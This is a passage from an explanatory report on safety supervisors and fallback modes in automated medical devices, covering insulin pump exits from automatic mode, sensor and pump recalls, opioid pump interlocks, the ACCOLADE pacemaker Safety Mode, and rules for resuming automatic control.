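The 670G became the first commercial hybrid closed-loop insulin system in 2017. In its main trial, which had no control group, the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 69% to 74% in adults and from 60% to 67% in adolescents, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems*. These gains depended on users staying in automatic mode, which many could not do for long.

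The pump left automatic mode when glucose stayed above 300 for an hour or above 250 for three hours, or after four hours at its maximum insulin rate or two and a half hours at its minimum. Lost readings or a missed calibration (a finger-prick measurement that corrects the sensor) could also end automatic mode by way of Safe Basal. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that the pump required two to four calibrations a day.

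The pump stopped adjusting insulin automatically if four hours at the maximum rate had not brought glucose down, because the tube into the skin might be blocked and the pump could not detect every blockage directly. But eating a large pizza could produce the same readings. Automatic adjustment would then stop while glucose was high, and the patient, perhaps at night, would have to do a finger-prick test before it restarted.

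Children on hybrid systems of this generation left automatic mode 8.4 times a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 times a week by the third month, according to *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*. They were still calibrating the sensor 3.4 times a day. Practice seems to have helped, but leaving automatic mode about every other day is still too often for a device meant to reduce work.

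*Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* describes 71 children who started on a hybrid system. Their time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months, so their time outside it rose from about 37 to about 62 hours a week. Six children gave up automatic mode within six months, and four more stopped using the system later.

Adults stopped using automatic mode too. Rayhan Lal and colleagues followed 79 children and adults who had started it on the 670G, and a third had stopped within a year, most often because of trouble with the sensor. A supervisor that intervenes too readily may therefore fail to protect patients because they switch it off. Counting false activations only among the remaining users leaves these patients out.

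### What later systems changed

Medtronic's next system, the MiniMed 780G, intervenes less readily. It can stay at its maximum insulin rate for seven hours instead of four, and in Safe Basal for four hours instead of 90 minutes. High glucose alone no longer ends automatic mode. The controller also gives automatic correction doses, so glucose should stay high less often.

In the main trial of this more advanced system, participants spent over 94% of the time in automatic mode and left it 1.2 times a week. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* lists the most common causes as users switching the mode off (0.3 exits a week), missed calibrations (0.3) and expired sensors (0.2). Exits for the last two reasons came after Safe Basal had timed out. About a quarter of all exits happened overnight.

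Results in ordinary use were similar. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 users, who spent 94% of the time in automatic mode. They averaged 0.9 exits a week, and the system caused 0.4 of these. They spent about ten hours a week outside automatic mode, compared with 62 for the Australian children at six months. The groups are not directly comparable, since the Australian figures cover only children.

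The FLAIR trial is a fairer test because it compared the 670G with the newer system in the same kind of patient. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that adolescents and young adults using the newer system spent more time in the target range, spent a similar amount of time with low glucose, and had fewer alerts. Looser exit criteria did not lead to more lows overall. Medtronic changed the controller at the same time, so FLAIR cannot show how much of the improvement came from the exit criteria.

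These trials also do not settle whether longer periods without a check make rare accidents more likely. The main trial recorded no ketoacidosis in 20,229 patient-days, or only about 55 patient-years. By a standard statistical rule, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per 100 patient-years.

Factory-calibrated sensors remove one common cause of exits from automatic mode. Tandem's Control-IQ used such a sensor in its 2019 randomised trial and was in automatic mode for a median of 90% of the time over six months. However, these sensors also remove the need for routine finger-pricks, which can show the patient that the sensor is wrong.

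### From pressure on the sensor to high glucose

A glucose sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells just under the skin. When someone sleeps on the sensor, the pressure reduces the flow of blood and fluid around its filament while nearby cells keep using glucose, so the reading drops even though glucose in the rest of the body has not fallen.

Suppose a woman's true glucose is 140 mg/dL at 2 a.m., and she rolls onto her sensor. The pressure lowers the next readings to 115, 90 and 65. A predictive pump will probably forecast a steep fall and stop insulin by 2:10, before the reading is low. She sleeps through the alarm.

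If she rolls off the sensor at 2:40, the readings recover and the pump soon restarts. At a basal rate of 0.8 units an hour, she has missed about half a unit. If one unit lowers her glucose by 50, it will end up about 25 higher than it would have been, at roughly 165. If she stays on the sensor until the two-hour limit, she misses 1.6 units and her glucose ends up at about 220. Eating sugar in response to the alarm would raise it further.

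High blood sugar from a short interruption in insulin delivery is unpleasant but rarely dangerous, and a hybrid system can correct it once the glucose readings are right again. Ketoacidosis takes a longer interruption. Without enough insulin, fat cells release fatty acids, which the liver turns into ketones that make the blood acidic. Pump users are vulnerable because a pump holds only fast-acting insulin, so they have no long-acting dose to fall back on. Ketones can start to build up within a few hours after delivery stops completely.

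Repeated pressure on the sensor overnight could withhold insulin for that long, and so could a sensor that always reads low. If the sensor always reads low, a simple suspension feature would at least restart insulin after two hours. A hybrid controller has no such time limit on its own decisions and may keep insulin near zero for as long as the reading stays low. The 670G's unpopular limit of two and a half hours at the minimum rate guarded against this fault by making patients check their blood glucose.

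A smaller constant sensor error may be harder to notice, because the controller keeps the reading on target while the patient's true glucose stays too high. No alarm sounds and no exit criterion applies, so she may not find out for days unless she feels unwell or does a finger-prick test.

Measuring ketones directly could help with the worst cases. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised Abbott's Libre Duo, the first wearable device that continuously monitors both glucose and ketones. Low glucose readings with rising ketones would be a reason to suspect too little insulin rather than too much. But pressure or a manufacturing fault might affect both measurements, so the ketone reading is not a fully independent check.

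### The FreeStyle Libre 3 correction

In November 2025, Abbott announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings over an extended period. The correction covered about 3 million sensors in the United States (Abbott, 2025). They came from one of several production lines, and the company estimated that about half had already been used or had expired. *FDA recall Z-1021-2026* gives the cause as a manufacturing problem that may let carbon build up in the sensor.

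When Abbott announced the correction, it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all in other countries. It described them as "potentially associated" with the fault. By 7 January 2026, serious injuries had risen to 860 and deaths remained at seven, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The agency put the recall in its most serious class.

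The manufacturing fault is established, but it may not have contributed to every reported injury. Some reports may describe people who wore an affected sensor but fell ill for another reason, and other people may have been harmed without anyone suspecting the sensor, so the true number could be lower or higher than 860. Dividing 860 by 3 million would not give the rate of injury per sensor, because the reports come from around the world and the 3 million sensors are only those in the United States.

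The FDA warns that patients who trust a falsely low reading may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. An automated pump could also skip or delay insulin because of such a reading, without the patient's approval, and some automated pumps work with these sensors. The FDA notice does not separate injuries involving automated pumps from the rest, so the 860 reports are evidence about false readings, not automatic suspension.

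McCune Law Group, which represents a Californian man's family in a lawsuit, says his sensor showed 68 when his blood glucose was 551. The complaint alleges that he ate sugar in response and died after cardiac arrests, a week before Abbott's announcement. No court has so far found this to be true. An error that large would make any pump with low-glucose suspension stop delivering insulin.

Abbott first learned of the problem partly from users, who reported incorrect low readings, according to its *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION*. The company's announcement says internal testing confirmed the fault. A supervisor watching one sensor might have missed it, since that sensor's readings could be consistent with one another. Comparing finger-prick results across thousands of users would have been more likely to reveal a bad production line.

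### Stops that wait for the patient

The suspension rules in ASPIRE In-Home and PROLOG restart insulin automatically. Pumps also stop for suspected mechanical faults, but delivery then often does not resume until the user responds.

In October 2025, Tandem warned users of its Mobi pump that the software could wrongly detect a fault in the vibration motor and shut down the pump. The software looks for faults by checking the current through the motor. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* lists four serious injuries and no deaths as of 4 November 2025.

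Stopping insulin delivery was out of proportion even to a real fault, because the motor only helps to alert the user and the pump can also sound an alarm. A tiered design could have relied on that alarm, asked the user to arrange a replacement, and kept delivering insulin in the meantime. Tandem told affected users to switch to a backup method of delivery.

A second fault in the same model has led to far more reports. Some Mobi pumps falsely detect a blockage in the tubing and suspend insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. The FDA had counted 1,248 reported serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). As with the Libre sensors, the reports do not prove that the fault caused the injuries, and a rate cannot be calculated without the number of pumps in use.

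Still, this figure is the most direct evidence in this section of harm from false activation. It also shows that the harm depends heavily on when delivery restarts. If a false stop ends after two hours, the woman in the example misses 1.6 units of insulin. If she sleeps for seven hours and the pump stays off until she restarts it, she misses 5.6 units. An automatic restart would be risky if the tube really were blocked, but the pump could briefly try again and check whether the pressure rises again.

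### Stopping an opioid pump

After surgery, many patients control their own pain relief with a pump. When the patient presses a button, the pump delivers a small dose of an opioid such as morphine into a vein, then does not respond to further presses for several minutes. Patient control is itself a safeguard, because a patient who becomes too drowsy stops pressing the button.

Too much opioid slows breathing and can stop it altogether. Patient-controlled pumps reduce this risk because a patient who is too sedated to press the button can't request more doses. This safeguard fails if a relative presses the button for a sleeping patient, or if a nurse enters the wrong drug concentration. Pumps also have programmed dose limits, but staff can override some of them.

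An interlock adds a second safeguard by connecting the pump to a monitor and stopping the pump when the readings worsen. The monitor can be a pulse oximeter on the finger, which measures how much oxygen the blood carries, or a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath and counts breaths. Many patients receive extra oxygen after surgery, which can keep the oximeter reading normal for some time while breathing becomes dangerously weak. A capnograph can detect the slower breathing sooner.

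Stopping the pump does not remove the opioid already in the body. If the patient's breathing is failing, staff have to support it and may have to give naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids. So the interlock has to act early enough that the patient can recover once the doses stop, or that help can arrive in time.

### How fast the interlock has to be

David Arney, Miroslav Pajic, Insup Lee and colleagues analysed this timing in a 2010 paper and in later work. They studied a system in which an oximeter, a pump and a supervisor communicate over a hospital network, and asked whether the pump always stops before the patient reaches a critical state.

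The analysis used two models. A detailed simulation of how the drug moves through the body gives the shortest time in which a patient could go from the alarm threshold to the critical state. A simpler model contains only the devices' states and delays. Software called a model checker searches every possible sequence of events in the simpler model for one that ends badly, whereas simulation covers only the sequences that someone thinks to run.

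The core of the argument is a sum of worst-case delays:

monitor + message to supervisor + decision + message to pump + pump stop + remaining drug effect ≤ time to critical state.

The last delay on the left accounts for the drug's effect, which can keep growing after the pump stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient could become critical 180 seconds after crossing the threshold. The monitor takes 20 seconds to process its signal, the two messages take 1 second each, the decision takes 1 second, the pump takes 2 seconds to stop, and the drug's effect grows for another 120 seconds. The total is 145 seconds, so the design is safe with 35 seconds to spare.

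That margin is also the longest the supervisor can take to check whether the alarm is real. A persistence rule could wait 30 seconds, but not 60. Designers can thus calculate how many false alarms they can filter out this way, instead of choosing the delay by intuition. However, the calculation depends on the model's figure of 180 seconds, which may not hold for a patient with sleep apnoea or damaged kidneys.

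If the supervisor sends a "stop" command and the network loses it, the pump keeps running. The researchers showed that a simple interlock could fail in this way. They proposed that the supervisor instead regularly give the pump permission to run, but only for as long as delivery would be safe if no further message arrived. When the permission expires, the pump stops without a command.

Insulin suspension uses time limits in the opposite way, because the pump resumes delivery when the limit expires. Both designs follow from what the patient can tolerate. Someone with type 1 diabetes cannot go long without insulin, whereas a patient can survive without an opioid, though possibly in severe pain.

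### Pain from false stops

An interlock that stops delivery whenever data are missing will do so often, because oximeters slip off fingers and movement or cold hands can disturb the signal. If delivery depends on permissions that expire, an unreliable network can interrupt pain relief even when every reading is normal.

Accurate readings can also trigger too many stops. In the 2020 PRODIGY study, Ashish Khanna and colleagues continuously monitored 1,335 patients receiving opioids on general wards and detected at least one episode of respiratory depression in 46%. The criteria included breathing no more than five times a minute for three minutes, and a pause in breathing of over 30 seconds. An interlock with the same criteria would have interrupted treatment for nearly half of these patients, most of whom were probably not about to stop breathing permanently.

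Under the threshold formula given earlier, a short pause is easy to justify because a needless one does little harm, but the harm grows with the length of the pause. A patient who sleeps through a needless pause may wake in severe pain several hours later, and the pump's waiting time between doses then slows her return to pain relief. Withholding the opioid for too long can also harm breathing, because pain after chest or abdominal surgery makes people breathe shallowly and avoid coughing, which can lead to lung infections.

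Milder steps can come before stopping the pump. The pump could sound an alert and ask the patient to press a button, which a dangerously sedated patient is unlikely to do. It could stop any continuous infusion but still allow a small dose on request, or pause for a few minutes while a nurse checks the finger clip. Each step has to fit within the same timing limit. In the invented example, the supervisor could wait up to 35 seconds for an answer before it had to stop the pump.

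## Fallback modes and the return to automatic control

When a pump stops because of a suspected fault, as Tandem's Mobi did, it carries out a response that the manufacturer chose in advance, often by years, without knowing which fault would occur or what the patient would be doing. The devices in this section follow conventional rules, but an AI supervisor that ended automatic control would also need a safe mode to switch to and a way to resume automatic control.

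### What the standard and the FDA ask for

IEC 60601-1-10 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for closed-loop medical devices. The FDA uses the standard's definition of a fallback mode and recommends that manufacturers follow its requirements for such modes. The agency adds that both disturbances in the patient and broken parts can make automatic control unsafe, and that the device should detect them.

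According to the FDA, nothing should impede the user from safely taking over the treatment while a device is in a fallback mode. A setting that nobody can change would break this rule, as would a menu that only the manufacturer's staff can open. If the mode depends on the user to act, the manufacturer should consider how long she takes to react, whether she has access to the controls and what training she needs.

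Suppose an anaesthetic pump loses its sensor and holds its last rate, which could harm the patient after four minutes. An anaesthetist at the bedside might notice the alarm in 30 seconds and set a new rate in another minute. An anaesthetist who is supervising two operating rooms and needs three minutes to walk back would be too late, even though the device behaved the same way. The FDA therefore advises manufacturers to verify that users can do the expected tasks, and to record how they respond to faults during clinical studies.

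The user also needs to know what has happened. In the FDA's example, a device that loses its sensor and continues to give a drug at a predetermined level should show the user why it switched modes, how to fix the problem, how much drug it has given and how the patient's vital signs have changed. Marks and colleagues cite a similar requirement in the standard, that the display show the system's state, mode and intent in a way that matches the operator's understanding of the system. Without that information, a nurse could assume that the device is still adjusting the dose.

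### Choosing a mode

The FDA does not prescribe a particular fallback mode, and it notes that a safe measure for one group of patients may not be safe for another. Marks and colleagues suggest a fixed setting within the safe and therapeutic range, but accept that some devices should turn off or return to manual control. Designers have roughly five options:

| Fallback mode | When it works well | Main weakness |
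|---|---|---|
| Off | The patient can go without treatment until someone fixes the fault | All benefit ends |
| Fixed output | The patient's needs are fairly steady | Treatment no longer follows changes in the patient |
| Last known good setting | The fault is short and the patient's condition stays the same | The setting may suit only the moment it came from |
| Simpler controller | Treatment has to respond to the patient | It still needs a working sensor |
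| Manual control | A trained user is present and awake | Nobody may be there to take over |

The last known good setting is hard to identify when a fault begins before the monitor detects it. Suppose a sensor starts to drift at noon, and the controller responds by raising a drug infusion from 10 to 16 millilitres an hour. If the monitor detects the drift at ten past twelve, the device has to return to 10, the setting from before the fault, rather than to its most recent setting of 16. The device may be unable to determine when the fault began, so a setting based on a longer record is often safer. The Safe Basal mode in Medtronic's insulin pumps takes this approach.

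A simpler controller, like the baseline controller in the Simplex architecture, still responds to the patient. But it offers little protection if it relies on the part that failed, and it can be more sensitive to interference than the controller it replaces, as happened with the pacemakers described below.

### An epilepsy implant that stops treating

Marks and colleagues describe three neurostimulators with very different fallback modes. Several of the authors work for manufacturers, and NeuroPace staff helped review the description of the company's RNS System.

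The RNS System's limit of five therapies per detected event, described earlier, is a restricted mode that usually ends by itself. The clinician also sets a maximum number of stimulation episodes per day. If an oversensitive detector uses them all on harmless activity, the implant could have none left for a real seizure later that day.

Three kinds of reset stop treatment altogether. When the battery voltage falls too low, the implant suspends stimulation, detection and all measurements. After an internal error that it cannot recover from, it delivers no treatment until a clinician reprograms or replaces it. The reset after electrosurgery, described earlier, also lasts until a clinician reprograms the implant.

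Turning off is defensible here, because an implant with faulty electronics might deliver a harmful current to the brain. The harm from losing treatment depends on how long the patient waits for an appointment. In a study of patients treated after the device's approval, seizures fell by 82% overall among the 255 people in the main effectiveness analysis. For a patient whose seizures had fallen from ten a month to about two, a three-week wait would bring five or six extra seizures if the whole benefit disappeared at once. The true number is probably lower, because the benefit can take months to build up and may fade slowly too.

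The implant cannot count those seizures, because the reset has also turned off detection. It normally stores 28 days of hourly event counts, but these would have a gap where the clinician most needs the data. A fallback mode that stopped stimulation but kept recording would be more useful, if the fault allowed it.

### What it costs to revert to continuous brain stimulation

Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease has a better fallback mode because it can revert to continuous stimulation, which already works well. The adaptive controller usually follows the strength of beta activity, a brain rhythm of about 13 to 30 cycles per second that tends to strengthen when movement is slow. Interference from the heart overlaps with this frequency range, and artefacts from the stimulation can overload the amplifier.

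ADAPT-PD, the pivotal trial of Medtronic's adaptive system, compared continuous stimulation with single-threshold and two-threshold adaptive control. Its results give an idea of what a patient loses by reverting to continuous stimulation. Marks and colleagues report that patients on the two-threshold version had 1.3 more hours a day of "on" time, when treatment controls their symptoms without troublesome involuntary movements, and 1.6 fewer hours of "off" time, when symptoms return.

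By these figures, the average patient would lose about nine hours of good symptom control during a week in the fallback mode. If the loss is spread evenly over 16 waking hours a day, the patient would lose two or three minutes during half an hour of interference. Battery life is a minor consideration, because the adaptive modes used only 13% to 15% less energy than continuous stimulation, and neither difference was statistically significant.

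Patients who could choose their preferred adaptive mode gained slightly more than the estimate, 1.4 hours of "on" time, and some individuals will have gained much more or nothing at all. The trial tested continuous stimulation as a planned treatment, whereas a device that reverts without warning may use a setting that a clinician last checked a year ago, or change the current abruptly. Either could make the fallback mode worse than it was in the trial.

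Even so, a needless switch does so little harm that fairly weak evidence justifies reverting. Suppose that following a corrupted signal all day would give the patient four fewer hours of "on" time than continuous stimulation would (an invented figure). By the threshold formula given earlier, reverting is worthwhile when the probability of a corrupted signal exceeds 1.3/(1.3 + 4), or about 25%. A good fallback mode thus lets the supervisor intervene earlier than it could if the only fallback were to turn the stimulator off, because a needless switch would then do far more harm and the threshold would be much higher.

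### Signal checks in spinal cord stimulation

Spinal cord stimulators treat chronic pain by activating nerve fibres in the back of the spinal cord. The cord moves when the patient bends or coughs, so the same current can activate many more fibres at one moment than at the next. Some devices measure the fibres' combined response to each pulse, the evoked compound action potential (ECAP), and adjust the next pulse to keep it near a target.

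The ECAP is easy to corrupt. Marks and colleagues list broken wires, overloaded amplifiers, airport scanners, shop theft detectors and induction cooktops among the possible causes. They recommend "trust checks", which regularly test whether the signals still fit the assumptions behind automatic control. A negative ECAP amplitude, for instance, is physiologically impossible, and designers need to decide in advance how the device should respond to one.

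When a check fails, the stimulator may revert to a fixed current, which someone must choose in advance. Suppose the controller has raised the current to 8 milliamps because the patient's position has moved the cord away from the electrode, and a shop's theft detector then disturbs the signal. If the device keeps the last good current and the patient moves so that the cord comes closer, 8 milliamps may be painfully strong. A lower current that the clinician has tested in several positions would avoid this, but it would relieve pain less in some of them.

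The patient should also know that the device has switched to the fixed mode. In automatic mode, a quick controller can reduce the current during a cough before it becomes uncomfortable, but the fixed mode lacks this protection. A patient who doesn't know about the switch might conclude that the treatment has stopped working.

### How a backup mode harmed pacemaker patients

The clearest evidence of harm from a fallback mode comes from Boston Scientific's ACCOLADE family of pacemakers, which includes devices that coordinate the two ventricles in people with heart failure. All of them have a backup called Safety Mode, meant to keep the heart beating after a critical failure.

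In its first notice to doctors, Boston Scientific (2024) traced the problem to the battery. Variations in how workers assembled it had left an unexpected concentration of lithium salts in some devices, which could raise the battery's internal resistance as it aged. The voltage that a battery supplies is

V = E − I × R,

where E is its voltage with nothing connected, I the current that the device draws, and R the internal resistance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 2.8 volts, R has risen to 200 ohms and the pacemaker needs at least 2 volts. Ordinary pacing at 0.01 milliamps lowers the voltage by only 0.002 volts. A radio session at 5 milliamps lowers it by a full volt, to 1.8, and the pacemaker resets.

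Three resets within 48 hours trigger Safety Mode. This persistence rule treats repeated resets as evidence of a serious failure, but a weak battery and a radio could cause all three resets even though the battery could still power normal pacing. About 70% of the Safety Mode events known in December 2024 happened while clinic staff were reading the device during a check-up.

According to the FDA's *Pacemaker Recall*, Safety Mode is irreversible once it starts, so surgeons have to replace the pacemaker. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) lists the mode's fixed settings. The device stimulates only the ventricles, at 72.5 beats per minute, and no longer coordinates them with the upper chambers. It uses strong 5-volt pulses, which drain the battery faster and may make the chest muscles or diaphragm twitch.

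Safety Mode is a simpler controller that still withholds a pulse whenever it senses a natural heartbeat. It senses between the tip of the lead and the pacemaker's metal case, with high sensitivity, so it can misread electrical signals from the chest muscles as heartbeats. A patient who needs pacing might then get no pulses while pushing open a heavy door. The mode switches to steady pacing if it detects interference, but it may not classify muscle signals as interference.

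On most pacemakers, a doctor can force steady pacing by holding a magnet over the implant. Boston Scientific's Safety Mode disables this response, and doctors cannot change its settings with a programmer. These restrictions are hard to reconcile with the FDA's advice that a fallback mode should not impede a user who takes over. But the FDA issued that guidance years after the company designed these pacemakers, and the agency says implants may need further considerations.

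### Who was at risk

Three groups of patients were at particular risk: people whose hearts have no adequate rhythm of their own, people who need the heart's chambers to beat in coordination, and people whose muscle signals might suppress pacing. Doctors cannot reliably identify the third group in advance, because muscle exercises in the clinic do not predict whose pacing will be suppressed. Boston Scientific cites a study by Caughron and colleagues in which 52% of at-risk patients whose pacemakers entered Safety Mode had a major complication. These complications included near-fainting, injuries from falls, pauses in the heartbeat and death.

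The first recall covered about 203,000 pacemakers built before September 2018, a company spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The later notice gives separate figures for these and the rest of the family:

| Group | Devices distributed | Safety Mode events | Events per 10,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recall | 203,300 | 1,069 | 53 |
| All others | 1,636,200 | 291 | 1.8 |

The raw rates understate the eventual risk because the fault appears only when a pacemaker has about four years of battery life or less left, and many of the newer devices have not reached that point. Among the devices that coordinate the ventricles, the company puts the rate at 3.27% after 117 months in the first group and 1.16% in the rest.

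The FDA's first recall notice listed 832 injuries and two deaths. By 18 March 2026, Boston Scientific had reported 2,557 serious injuries and four deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*. The FDA does not break down the injuries, and they may not all have resulted from a loss of pacing. The company says early replacement is the most common clinical outcome, so many reports may describe operations that patients would otherwise have had years later.

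The Heart Rhythm Alliance, a patient charity, describes Safety Mode as a bridge to a new pacemaker, but replacing the device has its own dangers. Surgeons often stop bleeding with an electric current, which Safety Mode can mistake for heartbeats. The metal case is also part of the pacing circuit, so the pulses stop working as soon as the surgeon lifts the device out of the chest. If the patient has no heart rhythm of her own, the surgical team has to plan for pacing to fail during the operation.

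Doctors could not stop using the radio, because they needed it to find out which pacemakers had failed. According to the FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024), only an office visit or remote monitoring can reveal that a device is in Safety Mode. Boston Scientific therefore advised replacing pacemakers in the recalled group early, once four years of battery life remained, but only for at-risk patients. It suggested that at-risk patients who kept their pacemakers beyond that point lie down during check-ups, with resuscitation equipment and trained staff available.

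### Adding milder steps by software

In August 2025 Boston Scientific released an update that added two milder steps before Safety Mode. The pacemaker now tests its battery every day with radio bursts lasting a few milliseconds. If the battery's resistance is elevated, the clinic receives an alert. If it keeps rising, the pacemaker turns off long-range radio communication but continues pacing unchanged. Clinicians can still reach the device with a wand held close to it. The daily test shortens battery life by about one day for every ten years.

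The second step restricts the function that was causing the resets and leaves the function that keeps the patient alive unrestricted. A designer could have included this restriction from the start by considering which load was pulling the voltage down, as well as how often the device had reset.

The update had its own faults. It did not turn off the brief automatic wake-ups that the radio uses to start remote monitoring, which could still push a pacemaker with a weak battery into Safety Mode, though much less often than full radio sessions. A magnet near the pacemaker could also distort the daily test and make the software turn off the radio when the battery was healthy. This did not affect pacing, but it ended remote monitoring, which the first version of the software had no way to restore.

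Another update in March 2026 corrected both faults. Some risk remains for people who depend on pacing, are not on remote monitoring, and have certain longer-life models with three years or less of battery life left, because the close-range wand might still trigger Safety Mode in the clinic. The FDA also warns that the battery alert may be too sensitive and could lead doctors to remove pacemakers unnecessarily. An alert that leads to unnecessary surgery is not a mild intervention. Boston Scientific offers individual advice on how soon to replace a device after an alert, and is developing another update.

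### When the fault counts as cleared

None of the updates lets a pacemaker leave Safety Mode. Where a return to automatic control is possible, Marks and colleagues require that the device's records indicate the fault is gone and that the entrance criteria for automatic control are met. The entrance criteria matter because the patient's condition may have changed during the fault.

The device can test for recovery only if its fallback mode produces the necessary signal. In spinal cord stimulation, an ECAP appears only when the current is strong enough to activate nerve fibres. If the fallback current is too weak, there is no ECAP to check, and the stimulator could stay in its fixed mode long after the patient has left the airport scanner. An occasional stronger test pulse would solve this if the patient can tolerate it. The RNS System has a similar problem after a reset because it is no longer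 measuring anything.

Designers can require the checks to pass for a set time. This works well for an induction cooktop, which stops interfering when the patient walks away. It is less reliable for a damaged wire that makes contact most of the time. If such a wire has a 90% chance of passing each check, and the checks are independent, it will pass ten in a row about 35% of the time and 60 in a row only about 0.2% of the time. In practice, wire failures tend to cluster, for instance when the patient bends, so a long run of good readings overnight proves little. Measuring the wire's electrical resistance during movement would be stronger evidence.

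An AI controller adds a kind of fault that does not clear on its own. Marks and colleagues recommend that a drop in a model's accuracy should trigger an alert, a human review or a return to a validated fallback mode. If one unusual input caused the drop, the device could resume automatic control once the inputs are normal again. If the patient's disease has progressed beyond anything in the training data, the model will stay inaccurate until someone retrains and revalidates it.

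During fallback, the model could keep calculating doses without delivering them, as the network did in the Neural Simplex experiments. Engineers could compare these doses with what the fallback mode or the clinician gave. The comparison would reveal large errors, but it can't fully establish that the model is safe, because nobody sees how the patient would have responded to the withheld doses.

### Doses the controller does not know about

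The FDA advises asking about treatment given by hand before resuming automatic control, and an example shows why. Suppose an insulin pump leaves automatic mode and the patient injects 4 units with a pen. Two hours later the sensor is working again, her glucose is 200 milligrams per decilitre, and half of the injected insulin has yet to act. If one unit lowers her glucose by 40, the remaining 2 units will bring it down to 120 without further treatment.

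A controller with a record of the injection needs to give only 0.25 units to reach a target of 110. Without that record, it will calculate a dose of 90/40, or 2.25 units, even if the sensor, pump and algorithm are all working correctly. Together with the 2 units already in her body, that dose would lower her glucose by 170, to 30, which could be fatal.

A prompt depends on the patient's memory, and she may forget insulin she injected while half asleep. The controller could resume with a tighter dose limit and keep it in place until any forgotten injection would have worn off. If she had not injected, this would leave her glucose high for longer, but that is usually less harmful than giving her too much insulin.

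An adaptive brain stimulator has no such stock to account for. It measures beta activity, which already reflects the patient's medication, so an extra tablet taken during the interruption should show up in the signal. It therefore depends less on a complete history, although the clinician still needs one to understand how the patient has been.

### Which setting to resume

The controller can restart from its old setting, from the output the patient is receiving now, or from a default chosen by the clinician. The FDA asks that switching between control algorithms not harm the treatment, which is a reason to avoid sudden jumps in output. Control engineers usually start the controller at the current output and let it move gradually towards the output it calculates, a method they call bumpless transfer.

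The method must also handle errors that built up during the interruption. Many controllers add up past errors and increase the output as the total grows. If such a controller keeps adding while a fixed mode is running, its total may become very large because its calculated output doesn't reach the patient. It would then deliver far too much when automatic control resumes. Engineers prevent this by freezing or resetting the total.

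For spinal cord stimulation, Marks and colleagues point out that designers must also decide which ECAP target to restore. The old target is suitable after a theft detector disturbs the signal for a few seconds. But if the electrode has shifted, the same measured response may correspond to a different number of active fibres, so restoring the old target could make the treatment too strong or too weak. The device cannot easily tell these cases apart, so after a suspected shift it should stay in the fixed mode until a clinician checks the target.

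### Repeated switching and who can end it

The hysteresis described earlier, which makes the conditions for returning to automatic control stricter than those for leaving it, reduces rapid switching between modes. It does not prevent repeated switching when a fault recurs every few hours, such as interference at a patient's workplace. The device could therefore require a longer period of good signals after each fallback before returning to automatic control, or stop returning by itself after a set number of attempts and alert someone to investigate.

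Such a limit on automatic returns can put patients at risk. The ACCOLADE pacemakers recovered by themselves after the first two resets, but the third put them permanently into Safety Mode, which may not be safe for even a day if the patient's heart needs uninterrupted pacing. A limit is safe only if the patient can tolerate the final mode until help arrives. A patient whose brain stimulator stays in continuous mode could tolerate it for months.

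The fallback modes differ most in who has to end them:

| What ends the mode | Example |
|---|---|
| The device, when its checks pass | Fixed current in spinal cord stimulation, if the designer allows an automatic return |
| The patient | Removing the magnet that suspends the RNS System |
| A clinician | Reprogramming the RNS System after electrosurgery |
| A surgeon | Replacing a pacemaker in Safety Mode |

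Patients can lose more treatment time to a rare fallback that needs an appointment to end than to a frequent one that ends by itself. A false switch to fallback that lasts ten minutes and happens every week takes away less than nine hours of treatment a year. A false reset that happens once every ten years and takes three weeks to correct averages about 50 hours a year, and the patient loses the three weeks in one stretch. Designers should therefore require much stronger evidence before a device enters a mode that only a clinician or surgeon can end, and have it try a self-ending mode first where the fault allows it.

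## Review by patients and clinicians

A fallback mode that only a clinician can end is safe only if the clinician arrives in time, and the same holds for any safeguard that relies on somebody's decision. The person has to notice a problem, understand it, reach the device and act, and the action then needs time to work. A human decision helps only if

notice + understand + reach + act + time to take effect ≤ time to harm.

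This resembles the timing rule for the opioid interlock, but people's response times vary far more than those of electronics. If most nurses answer an alarm within a minute but one in twenty takes six minutes, a design that allows three will fail at least one time in twenty. Designers therefore have to plan for slow responses and for times when nobody responds.

### Seconds, minutes and tens of minutes

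A person in ventricular fibrillation usually loses consciousness within 10 to 15 seconds, less time than the implanted defibrillators in APPRAISE ATP needed to deliver a shock. A doctor can still make useful decisions before an episode, when choosing the delays and heart-rate zones, and afterwards, when reviewing the recording.

During sedation for a colonoscopy, a nurse at the bedside has time to notice a problem, stop the drug and open the airway. Propofol, a fast-acting anaesthetic, takes a minute or two to reach its full effect. If it stops the patient's breathing, the oxygen in the lungs may last from about one minute to several, depending on how much extra oxygen the patient was receiving.

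With insulin, patients usually have tens of minutes to respond. In the earlier forecasting example, glucose stood at 104 milligrams per decilitre and was falling by 7 every five minutes. At that rate, it would reach 70 in about 24 minutes. It would reach 54, a common threshold for serious hypoglycaemia, in about 36 minutes. Sugar takes roughly 15 minutes to work, so the patient has about 20 minutes to notice the alarm and eat something if glucose is to stay above 54.

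That is enough time for someone who is awake, but a sleeping patient may not respond before it runs out. Bruce Buckingham and colleagues reported in 2005 that children and teenagers with diabetes woke to only 29% of individual glucose alarms at night. Repeating the alarm helped, but they still slept through about a third of the episodes. An insulin system that relies on the patient by day therefore needs an automatic response at night.

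### A shock the wearer can hold off

A wearable cardioverter-defibrillator is a vest that protects people at temporary risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, for instance while doctors wait to see whether a damaged heart recovers. Its electrodes rest on the skin, where movement and poor contact can easily disturb the signal, so the vest warns the wearer before it delivers a shock.

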